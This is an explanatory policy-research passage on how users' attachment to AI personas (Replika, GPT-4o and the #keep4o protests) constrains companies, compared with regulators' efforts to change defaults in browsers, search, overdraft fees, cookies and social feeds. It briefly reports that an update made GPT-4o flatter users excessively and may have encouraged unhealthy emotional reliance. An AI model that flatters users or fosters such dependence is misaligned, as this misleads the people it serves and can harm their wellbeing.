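OpenAI withdrew Pulse and GitHub removed its streak counter, and neither company brought the feature back. Companies have had more trouble changing or withdrawing personas. Replika changed its companions' behavior in 2023, and OpenAI removed a popular model from ChatGPT in 2025. Both partly reversed the change, Replika after seven weeks and OpenAI within days. Users' attachment to a persona can therefore limit a company's ability to change it, a form of firm-level lock-in. This limit matters most when the company has a good reason for the change, such as protecting children or making a model flatter people less.

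### Replika's update of 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app exposed minors to sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, worldwide and without warning. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man who had "married" his Replika in the app after a three-year relationship. One day that February, it began to rebuff him.

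On March 24, the company let anyone who had joined before February 1 switch back to the old version. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that the only remedy was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were", a post quoted in TweakTown's *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back*. Newer users did not get this option, so Replika was running the old version for people who had become attached to it before the change.

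*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023.

| | Before February 3 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |

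The daily share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points. It fell by about 1 point around the same date in 2022 and by about 4 points around a different Replika update in June 2023. Relative to those two comparisons, the effect was 12 to 15 points, and it lasted nearly a month.

The season and the usual complaints about updates are therefore unlikely explanations. But the posts cannot show how many users were distressed, because people with complaints are the most likely to post. The rise in mental health mentions also rests on just 63 posts. Replika had taken away something that subscribers paid for, so a demand for a refund does not necessarily express grief. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, they found that 65 clearly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

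De Freitas and colleagues call users' sense that a companion is no longer the same one "identity discontinuity." In their experiments, users of companion apps imagined an update and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn. Among 320 users, the average was 8 if nothing changed and 51 if the companion turned cold. Offering a way back to the old version lowered the average for a cold companion to 39, still well above the 8 for no change.

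A further experiment with 302 users separated the effect of changing the persona from that of changing the product's quality. Some users imagined that their companion had become much better at understanding them, while others imagined that it could now talk with thousands of people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. Both groups agreed that the app had become technically more capable. Average mourning was 21 in the first group and 40 in the second, compared with 14 for no change. An upgrade can therefore feel like a loss, though people may react differently to a real update than to an imagined one.

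### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from May 2024, the longest run of any model except the original. Many users liked its warm, complimentary manner, but in April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made it flatter people excessively.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that there was no transition period, and accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5. Many users complained on ChatGPT's Reddit forum. The next day Altman wrote there that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

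Thurrott reported that Altman soon admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much users valued GPT-4o's traits, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he also called the sudden removal a mistake. By August 12 all paying users could choose GPT-4o again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement of the model.

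In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. People who had chosen GPT-4o for emotional support could no longer be sure of getting it.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models had better personalities and more style controls, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, but this time OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule. Users got 15 days' notice, which was more than in August but fell short of the "plenty" that Altman had promised.

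The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was with people who could use it. Only paying users could select it, and Cohen and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of ChatGPT's users never pay, so the daily share among paying users was probably above 1%. The model switching that Turley confirmed may also have driven some fans away earlier.

OpenAI did not say which group of users the 0.1% referred to. If it meant the 392 million people who used the mobile app daily in December 2025, about 390,000 people chose GPT-4o on a given day. If they all had $20 monthly subscriptions and all canceled, OpenAI would lose about $94 million a year. With more than a billion users, it could afford that loss.

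GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's API, which lets developers build a model into their own software, so users could still reach it through other apps. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will end that access in January 2027.

### Who protested, and why

Protesters on X used the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read and labeled every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. About 6% did both.

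Lai also examined how people described losing the choice of model. Among posts that mentioned this loss, 28% used the language of rights and consent, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% in the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", but expressions of grief were not more common in those posts. Resentment at an imposed change may therefore explain part of the protest, apart from any attachment to GPT-4o, though 31 posts are too few to establish how much.

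Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the final retirement. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and each could count toward two categories:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
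|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style or quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11% |

GPT-4o mini, a language model, assigned these labels. Wu compared the reason labels with one human reader's on 200 posts and found moderate to good agreement, but has not yet checked the other labels this way.

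Neither study can show how common these feelings were among all ChatGPT users. In August 2025, 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, and Wu studied roughly one account for every 110,000 of them. Those accounts averaged about ten posts each. Most people who missed GPT-4o presumably never used the hashtag.

### Attachment or a better product?

A better successor would satisfy someone who wants GPT-4o back because it wrote better stories, but it might not satisfy someone who is attached to a persona and feels that a newer model is "not him". One user in Lai's sample had named the persona Rui and insisted that it was not Rui without GPT-4o.

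Complaints often mix the loss of a companion with worse performance. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes people who had lost something like a friend, as well as an English speaker who found that GPT-5 struggled with reasoning. Wu's category for style and quality also combines the two, since a "natural" reply may be both pleasant company and good writing.

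*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the common complaint that later GPT models had become cold and concluded that their empathy had not changed. It suggests treating the #keep4o protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than "a rational assessment of capability loss". But a clinical rating of empathy could miss humor, playfulness or a turn of phrase that a regular user would notice. A blind test would be more informative. Supporters who preferred GPT-4o's answers without knowing which model wrote them would be judging the product, while those who preferred the newer answers until they saw the labels would be attached to GPT-4o itself.

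Shared history does not seem to explain users' attachment to a persona. ChatGPT ties memory to the account, not the model, so users kept their saved memories when GPT-5 arrived, but many still felt they were talking to a stranger. Importing those memories into a rival assistant would not restore the persona either. Lai found few posts about switching to another assistant and argues that users saw the character as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so they could only protest.

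Much of GPT-4o's popularity also came from being the default. According to Willison (2025), Altman disclosed that only 7% of Plus users had used the slower reasoning models on a given day before GPT-5, although they could select them. The share rose to 24% after GPT-5 arrived. Many people had evidently used GPT-4o because it was already selected, and most of them accepted its replacement. A minority had come to see GPT-4o as a companion and fought to keep it, even though they had never chosen it.

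### What companies now offer

OpenAI gives longer notice than it did in August 2025. When it announced GPT-5.5's retirement in September 2026, it gave users on all plans about four weeks (Дорошенко, *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*). It will retire GPT-5.6 on December 23, again with about four weeks' notice, and make GPT-6.2 Sol the default (Qué!, *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto*, 2026). Platformer had called for at least several months' notice.

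| Model | Date it left ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, final retirement | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5.5 | October 14, 2026 | About four weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | December 23, 2026 (planned) | About four weeks |

Organizations get more time to adapt. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in business customers' custom chatbots until April 3, 2026 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Enterprise and education customers can also turn on some older models for a limited period (OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). A notice period makes withdrawal routine, which leaves the company less tied to any one model but does little to lessen users' attachment.

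With selectable styles, a user who picks "Friendly" and turns up the warmth depends less on a particular model, and OpenAI can replace the model underneath. But the settings also make explicit an expectation that the assistant's manner will last, so the company has to keep "Friendly" recognizable from one model to the next.

Anthropic has made the most formal promises. About 200 people attended a mock funeral for its Claude 3 models in San Francisco in August 2025. That November, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* acknowledged that retiring a model has downsides for users who value it. The company promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them, partly out of concern for their welfare.

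Preserving a retired model's weights does not give users access to it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says only that the company hopes to make past models available again at some point, and that users must move to new versions in the meantime. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available because it was popular and users were attached to it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic made no similar commitment for future models, since its costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it runs.

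### How locked in were the companies?

The strongest evidence against lock-in is that OpenAI retired GPT-4o and kept growing. Its weekly users rose from about 700 million in August 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. It has also retired models faster since then. GPT-5.5 lasted less than six months in ChatGPT, compared with 21 months for GPT-4o.

A small group kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six months after OpenAI had tried to remove it. Some users told OpenAI they had canceled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. In October 2026, eight months after the model was retired, supporters were still campaigning. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights so that others could run it. According to the proposal, OpenAI considered the model too outdated to keep but too valuable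 to release. Publishing the weights would let users keep the persona without OpenAI, which would no longer have to pay to run it. But OpenAI would permanently lose control of a model it thought encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance.

Users do not seem to need a long history with a model to protest its retirement. GPT-5.6 was at most seven months old when OpenAI announced its retirement, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that its fans called GPT-6.2 inferior. Their objection sounds more like a complaint about quality than grief, and it had not changed OpenAI's plans by early December. TechRadar's *I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me* reported that users also objected in November to losing familiar ChatGPT voices.

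The protest may have its most lasting effect on the models that replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and in January 2026 it made GPT-5.2's default manner more conversational. A minority of paying subscribers thus influenced the default manner for everyone else. Their influence has limits, because OpenAI changed the default style again in May and did not have to bring the old one back.

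## Have regulators reversed defaults in browsers, search, banking and cookies?

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within days because it ran ChatGPT and wanted to keep its subscribers. A regulator has a harder job because it has to make a company give up a profitable default, and the company usually still designs the screen on which people then choose. Regulators have tried this with web browsers, search engines, bank accounts and cookies, with effects ranging from almost nothing to a large shift.

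### Microsoft's browser screen

Microsoft built its browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows in the 1990s and made it practically impossible to remove. The market share of its main rival, Netscape, fell from over 70% to under 1% within a few years. In 2009, the European Commission made Microsoft commit to a choice screen, which makes users pick among rival products instead of receiving a preset one. From March 2010, European Windows users who had Internet Explorer as their default saw a list of browsers they could install.

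According to SCL's *Microsoft Fined by EU Commission*, people downloaded 84 million browsers through the browser choice screen before November 2010. But they may not have kept using the browsers they downloaded, and Internet Explorer was losing users worldwide at the time. *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) compared Europe with other rich countries that had no screen. It estimated that after a year the screen had lowered Internet Explorer's share by about 2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.6 to 3.6.

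From May 2011 to July 2012, Microsoft left the browser choice screen out of a Windows 7 update, and 15 million users in the EU didn't see it, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, or about €37 for each person affected. Microsoft admitted the failure and blamed a technical error. A remedy that runs on a company's own software evidently needs outside monitoring.

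### Three remedies for Google on Android

Google let Android phone makers include its Play app store only if they also preinstalled its search app and Chrome browser. Russia, Turkey and the EU all fined Google over such terms in 2017 or 2018, and each chose a different remedy. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compares the remedies by measuring how much Google's share of mobile searches changed in each place relative to countries without one.

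| | Russia | Turkey | European Economic Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2017 | 2019 | March 2020 |
| Remedy | Screen offering Google, Yandex and Mail.ru | New contracts that let phone makers pick another default; no screen | Screen offering Google and three rivals that had bid for a place |
| Who it reached | Owners of existing and new Android devices | Buyers of phones whose makers changed the default | People setting up a new Android device |
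| Google's share beforehand | About 60% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Fall in Google's share | Over 10 points | Over 10 points | Under 1 point |

The European screen reached few people because most Android users weren't setting up a new device. It also didn't always show the strongest rival. Until September 2021, search engines bid for the three places beside Google in each country, and a winner paid Google whenever somebody chose it, so an engine that earned a lot from each user could outbid a better-known one. Google later made the places free and showed up to twelve engines, with the five most popular at the top.

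In a 2023 version of the paper, Decarolis and colleagues estimated the effects of two changes to the European choice screen. Showing it on every Android device would have cut Google's share by about 3 percentage points, and so would guaranteeing a place on it to the top rival in each country. Either change would have improved on the actual screen, but the effect would still have been much smaller than in Russia.

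Local rivals probably explain much of the rest. A large share of Russians already used Yandex. Across all the countries, a search engine gained about 0.4 points more on phones for each extra point of desktop share it already had in that country. Privacy protection, which several of the smaller engines advertise, made no detectable difference.

Vasquez Duque disputes the use of Russia and Turkey as evidence for choice screens. Russia's screen offered only two alternatives, both Russian, and people may have had political reasons to choose a Russian one. However, Decarolis and colleagues found that anti-American feeling in surveys didn't rise and fall with Google's share. Turkey's remedy involved no screen, so Vasquez Duque is right that it can't show what a screen does.

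Turkey is still useful evidence about defaults. Yandex, which had brought the original complaint, wanted to expand there, and Huawei made Yandex the default on its phones once Google's contracts no longer prevented this. Many Huawei owners seem to have kept that default, much as many participants in the Allcott search experiment kept Bing after the payments ended. Google also withdrew its shopping service from Turkey in the same period, which made its search a little less useful there and may account for part of the fall.

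### The Digital Markets Act

Since March 7, 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to show choice screens for browsers and search engines. Its Article 6(3) also covers virtual assistants. Vasquez Duque estimates that the Act lowered Google's share of searches by less than 1% and Chrome's share of browsing by less than 2.5%. He thinks current shares mostly reflect what people want.

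The newest measurements, in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026), differ greatly from earlier ones. They are based on weekly counts of Firefox users in the 27 EU countries and 43 others from 2022 to 2025. From 15 months after the Digital Markets Act took effect, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on Apple devices than it would otherwise have been, and 12% higher on Android.

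Apple and Google applied the same law differently. Apple showed its browser choice screen to everyone who opened Safari after updating an iPhone, including people who had owned the phone for years. Google showed its screen mainly on new or reset devices. Apple now also replaces Safari with the chosen browser in the row of apps at the bottom of the home screen. On most Android phones, Chrome stays in that row whichever browser the owner picks.

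Akesson and colleagues roughly estimated the effect on Android users who saw the screen. In a survey, about 36% of people planned to buy a new phone within a year. If all of them saw the screen, the 12% rise implies an effect of 12 / 0.36, or about 33%, per person reached. Samsung phones make up about half of Android use in the EU, and some don't show the screen because Chrome isn't their default browser. If no Samsung phone showed it, the effect would be about 68%.

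Showing the choice screen a second time may also have helped. Apple's first screen let people tap "Not Now". In December 2024, Apple removed this option and showed the screen again to people who still had Safari as their default. Firefox use on Apple devices was about 59% above the expected level in the tenth month, when the new version arrived, and about 99% above it in the fourteenth. In its report on 2025, the European Commission credits its talks with gatekeepers for better choice screens.

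The large effect on Firefox is compatible with the small effect on market leaders because Firefox has few users on Apple devices. It averaged about 870,000 a day in the EU over the four years, or about 0.2% of the EU's population, so doubling that number takes very few users from Safari. The study can't show what happened to other browsers, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

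Mozilla reports in *Six Million Selections Later* that people have picked Firefox on browser choice screens more than six million times, and that those who do are five times more likely to keep using it. Some of that retention probably comes from the default itself. Once Firefox opens every link, a user who does nothing stays with it, just as she once stayed with Safari.

### The Google search case in the United States

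In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default on phones and in browsers. Google spent $26.3 billion on such deals in 2021. By then it had been the standard choice for about two decades.

Mehta's remedies of September 2025 were milder than the government wanted. He barred exclusive contracts and made Google share some of its search data with competitors, but he refused to order the sale of Chrome or to require choice screens. Google may still pay to be the default, but a later order limited default contracts to one year so that phone and browser makers can regularly reconsider.

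Mehta wrote in the ruling that generative AI had changed the course of the case, since companies such as OpenAI looked like better-funded challengers to Google than any search engine had been in years. This was a reason for restraint, but he also extended the ban on exclusive deals to Google Assistant and the Gemini app so that Google couldn't secure its position in assistants with the same kind of contract.

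The order doesn't govern how Google treats Gemini users. Google can keep memory on by default, and it can still pay a phone maker to preinstall Gemini as long as the deal doesn't shut out rivals.

Turkey's remedy also worked through contracts with phone makers, but it went further by banning payments that had the effect of making Google the exclusive default. In the United States, a rival that wants to be the default has to outbid Google, which can pay tens of billions of dollars. The states that joined the case argue on appeal that without a ban on payments, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

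A ban would also have drawbacks. Apple and Mozilla depend on the payments, and the Allcott experiment suggests that most people would keep using Google, while some would stay with a search engine they like less.

Google and the government enforcers have both appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that the enforcers want to keep the monopoly finding but overturn the part of the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the whole verdict thrown out, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so the appeals court had not ruled by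 early December 2026.

Google and the government are arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the order, and Google says the enforcers are demanding more than Mehta intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). In September 2026, another judge also declined to break up the company, in a separate case about its advertising tools. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that both judges found Google had broken the law but left it with the means to do so. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side.

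### Overdraft fees

In 2010 American regulators changed the default for debit card overdrafts directly, without asking customers to choose among competing providers. Until then, when a customer's debit card payment exceeded her balance, her bank would usually let it through and charge her a fee, on average $27. The law professor Lauren Willis, who examined what followed in *When Nudges Fail* (2013), calculates that a $27 fee on a $20 overdraft repaid after a week is equivalent to interest of over 7,000% a year. Among banks that a regulator studied in 2006, the 14% of customers who overdrew five or more times a year paid over 90% of the fees.

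The Federal Reserve's rule banned overdraft fees on cash machine withdrawals and one-time debit card payments unless the customer had signed up for overdraft coverage. Citing research on retirement savings, the regulators expected most people to stay with the new default. They also expected banks to try to get around the rule, so it required customers to sign up actively on a form that contained nothing else, and required banks to give the same account terms to people who declined.

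Within months, many of the customers who had paid banks the most in overdraft fees opted back in to overdraft coverage. One large bank reported in November 2010 that 53% of customers who used to overdraw ten or more times a year had signed up, compared with 21% of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. At a group of large banks studied by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, 45% of heavy users had signed up, compared with 15% of all accounts. By 2012, some of these banks were signing up more than half of their new customers.

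Willis describes how they did it, mostly within the letter of the rule:

- They removed the effort. Customers could sign up by pressing a button on a cash machine, and banks phoned frequent overdrafters or approached them in branches.
- They made people choose. New customers had to tick a yes or no box, so doing nothing was no longer possible.
- They presented the old setting as something to lose, with lines such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection".
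- They kept asking. Almost half of the people who signed up told a survey that they did so partly to stop the marketing.
- They benefited from confusion and sometimes added to it. Among those who signed up, 60% wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, which didn't exist.

In a 2012 survey of people who had paid one of these overdraft fees in the past year, over half believed they had never signed up.

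Willis concludes that the rule failed the people it was meant for, and the financial results reasonably support that. Average fees rose to between $30 and $35, and by one estimate the banks' total overdraft revenue, including fees on checks, fell by less than 15%. But the default did quite well at reducing the number of customers with this coverage. Before the rule, customers generally had it without asking. At the end of 2010, 85% of accounts at the large banks did not have it, and neither did 55% of the heavy users. *The Salience Theory of Consumer Financial Regulation* (Sarin, 2018) also describes the rule as having limited the banks' overdraft revenue.

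Overdraft revenue fell most steeply a decade later, and the default had little to do with it. From 2021, several large banks cut or abolished overdraft fees under pressure from regulators and from competitors that charged none. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau put revenue from overdrafts and bounced payments at $5.8 billion in 2023, about half the 2019 figure.

### When a new default holds

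A company has reason to push a user out of a new default when

p × g > m,

where p is the chance that contacting her will succeed, g is what the company earns if it does, and m is the cost of the contact. A customer who overdraws ten times a year at $27 is worth $270. If one call in four succeeds, each call brings in an average of $67.50, far more than it costs. For a customer who overdraws once every two years, the same call brings in about $3.40 over a year and is hardly worth making. The banks' efforts followed this pattern, so the default was weakest for the customers who stood to lose the most.

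| Default | Does the company profit from the old setting? | Can it reach people as they choose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrollment in retirement savings | No | Yes | Most employees stay in |
| No fee for exceeding a credit card limit | Barely, since the law caps the fee | Yes | Holds |
| No fee for debit card overdrafts | Yes, a great deal | Yes | Slips among heavy users |
| No tracking by iPhone apps | Yes, a great deal | Only through Apple's prompt | Most people refuse tracking |

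The credit card rule is the best comparison with overdrafts, because it also required customers to agree before a company could charge them the fee. It came with a cap on the fee, in practice $35 a month for each account holder. The cap lowered g enough that most card companies decided the remaining income wasn't worth the trouble and stopped charging it.

Apple's prompt affects p instead. Apps can argue for tracking before the prompt appears, but they can't change the wording of Apple's buttons or keep asking until the user gives in.

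Companies can sometimes draw people away from a default without controlling the form themselves. When Sweden introduced personal pension accounts, the government ran the enrollment and offered a cheap default fund. Fund companies advertised heavily, and the most expensive funds were very successful at drawing people away from the default. Swedes had little experience choosing funds, and Willis argues that people who are confused or unsure what they want are easier both to keep in a default and to talk out of one.

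By this reasoning, a rule that only switched an assistant's memory off by default would be easy to undermine. The company controls every screen, and the assistant is already talking with the user, so asking again to turn memory on would take almost no effort. The company would try harder the more it earned from memory, and it earns more where memories are used for advertising.

### Cookies and the consent banner

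A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep people logged in, and others let advertisers recognize the same person across many sites. Browsers have accepted them by default since the mid-1990s, but under EU law the default for tracking has changed from on to off. A 2002 law gave people the right to refuse cookies, and a 2009 amendment required sites to get consent before using any they didn't strictly need. The GDPR tightened the meaning of consent in 2018, and in 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box didn't count.

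Websites asked visitors for consent through a banner. The law required consent but didn't prescribe a design, so websites that earned money from tracking wrote the request themselves and could repeat it at every visit. Soon after the GDPR took effect, more than 60% of popular European websites had a consent notice. New companies supplied ready-made notices, and the banner itself became a convention.

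Experiments show that the wording and layout of consent notices strongly affect how many people accept tracking. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Christine Utz and colleagues (2019) tested different cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More people accepted tracking when they had a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighting the accept button or pre-ticking boxes also had a large effect. Fewer than 0.1% of visitors would have agreed to all the tracking under a strict reading of the law, which keeps everything off until the visitor turns it on.

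Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) checked the cookie banners of leading suppliers on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In their experiment with 40 people, moving the "reject all" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was very small, but many real sites had made the same change.

The privacy group noyb estimates that only 3 to 10% of people actively want tracking, while banner design can push consent rates up to 90% (GDPR Local's *Cookie Banner Reform*). Noyb campaigns against the industry and may have picked the widest gap, but its 3 to 10% range is similar to early estimates of the share of Americans who accepted tracking when Apple wrote the consent question.

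In January 2022 France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies took several clicks while accepting them took one. Google added a "Reject all" button in Europe that spring. More people could then refuse easily, but they still had to do it on each site.

A single browser setting would spare users repeated cookie prompts. An earlier attempt, the "do not track" request, failed because nobody had to obey it. When Microsoft announced in 2012 that its next browser would send websites this request by default, companies that tracked people promptly said they would ignore it.

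The European Commission tried to solve this problem in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law. Its Article 88b would let people give or refuse consent through an automatic signal, such as a browser setting. Websites would have to respect the signal, and all but the smaller browser makers would have to support it (Taylor Wessing). The proposal would also allow one-click consent that stays valid for six months (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*).

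On June 18, 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, removed the signal from its version. PPC Land attributes this to intense lobbying in which Google played a central part, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points to media and advertising groups. Germany, France and Poland were reportedly among the countries opposed (Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem*). The Parliament had yet to take a position that summer and could still restore the signal. noyb finds it baffling that governments calling for less red tape kept the banner. But publishers that depend on targeted advertising control only their own sites, and a signal would move the consent question elsewhere.

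Several US states, including California, Colorado and Connecticut, already legally recognize the Global Privacy Control, a signal that tells each site a visitor doesn't want their data sold or shared. IAPP counts at least 385,000 websites that have adopted it. But people have needed a privacy-focused browser or an add-on to send the signal, and Chrome, the most popular browser, belongs to an advertising company. From January 2027, a California law will require browser makers to offer a setting that sends such a signal, though users will still have to turn it on.

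## Have regulators reversed engagement features in feeds?

Regulators acted on the design of social media feeds later than on browsers and cookies. Most cases date from 2021 or after, when ranked feeds, infinite scroll and autoplay were already standard. In one case, the European Commission stopped a new feature within weeks of its launch.

### TikTok's reward program

In April 2024 TikTok released an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Adult users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following accounts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

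The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on how online platforms handle content and design, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. TikTok had not given the European Commission an assessment for its rewards program. On April 22 the Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the program, and two days later TikTok suspended it voluntarily. In August TikTok promised to withdraw the program from the EU permanently and not to launch a similar one there. The Commission made these commitments legally binding 105 days after opening the case.

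The Commission could open this case over a missing document, without first proving that the rewards had harmed anyone. TikTok also had little to lose by giving up the program, which was new, cost money to run and had reached only two EU countries. The case supports Collingridge's advice to act while change is easy. But the rewards were a minor feature, and TikTok might have given them up just as readily after five years.

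### The European cases on infinite scroll and autoplay

In 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission argues that constant new content puts users into "autopilot mode", that TikTok ignored warning signs such as how long minors used the app at night, and that its screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss. The finding, a formal accusation that TikTok can answer before the Commission decides, came two years after the Commission opened a broader investigation of the company in February 2024.

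The Commission made a similar finding against Meta in July and another against TikTok in November:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Features at issue | Changes the Commission suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, recommendations | Disable infinite scroll "over time", add effective breaks, adapt recommendations |
| July 10 | Meta | The same four on Facebook and Instagram | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make recommendations less engagement-oriented |
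| November 6 | TikTok | Repeated recommendations of similar videos, including on sadness or body image | Give more weight to users' stated preferences, stop relying on viewing time, make controls easier to reach |

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) also lists a July finding against TikTok on the protection of minors. The Commission had not announced a final decision in any of these cases by early December 2026, so the features remain in place.

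The suggestions for Meta are more specific than those for TikTok. Disabling TikTok's infinite scroll "over time" could mean phasing it out or cutting it off after a long session. Meta's would be off by default, but users could turn it back on, and Meta would have a strong incentive to ask them to, as American banks did with overdraft coverage. The July finding would therefore work better with limits on how and how often Meta may ask.

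TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It also rejected the November finding. TikTok had added a "not interested" button, but the Commission considered it ineffective (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

The legal argument is new. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) point out in *Addictive design on online platforms*, written for the European Parliament's research service, that the term "addictive design" does not appear in the DSA. The Commission relies instead on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, including risks to users' wellbeing. Negreiro and Anaç also connect the case to the law's ban on manipulative interfaces. PPC Land and other outlets have reported the findings as a challenge to the features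 themselves, but Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and describes the announcement as mainly strategic and symbolic.

The fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Negreiro and Anaç estimate TikTok's 2025 turnover at more than €30 billion, which would put the maximum at about €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker applies the percentage to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025. That would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

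TikTok could also lose a great deal by complying, more than it had at stake with the reward program. Its users spend an average of 137 minutes a day on the app, up from 27 in 2019, according to Negreiro and Anaç. Much of that growth reflects what people like about TikTok, but any change that shortens sessions would reduce the time it can sell to advertisers.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

A Dutch digital rights group, Bits of Freedom, got Meta to change its feeds much faster by suing the company directly. The DSA already required very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone wants to see. Facebook and Instagram had such feeds, but they were hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened the app or moved to another section.

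On October 2, 2025, an Amsterdam judge ordered Meta to make two changes for Dutch users, on penalty of €100,000 a day:

- Facebook and Instagram had to keep a user's choice of a non-profiled feed when she moved around the app or closed and reopened it.
- The option had to be directly and easily accessible in the places where the judge had found it wasn't, such as Instagram's home page on Android and the Reels video sections of both services.

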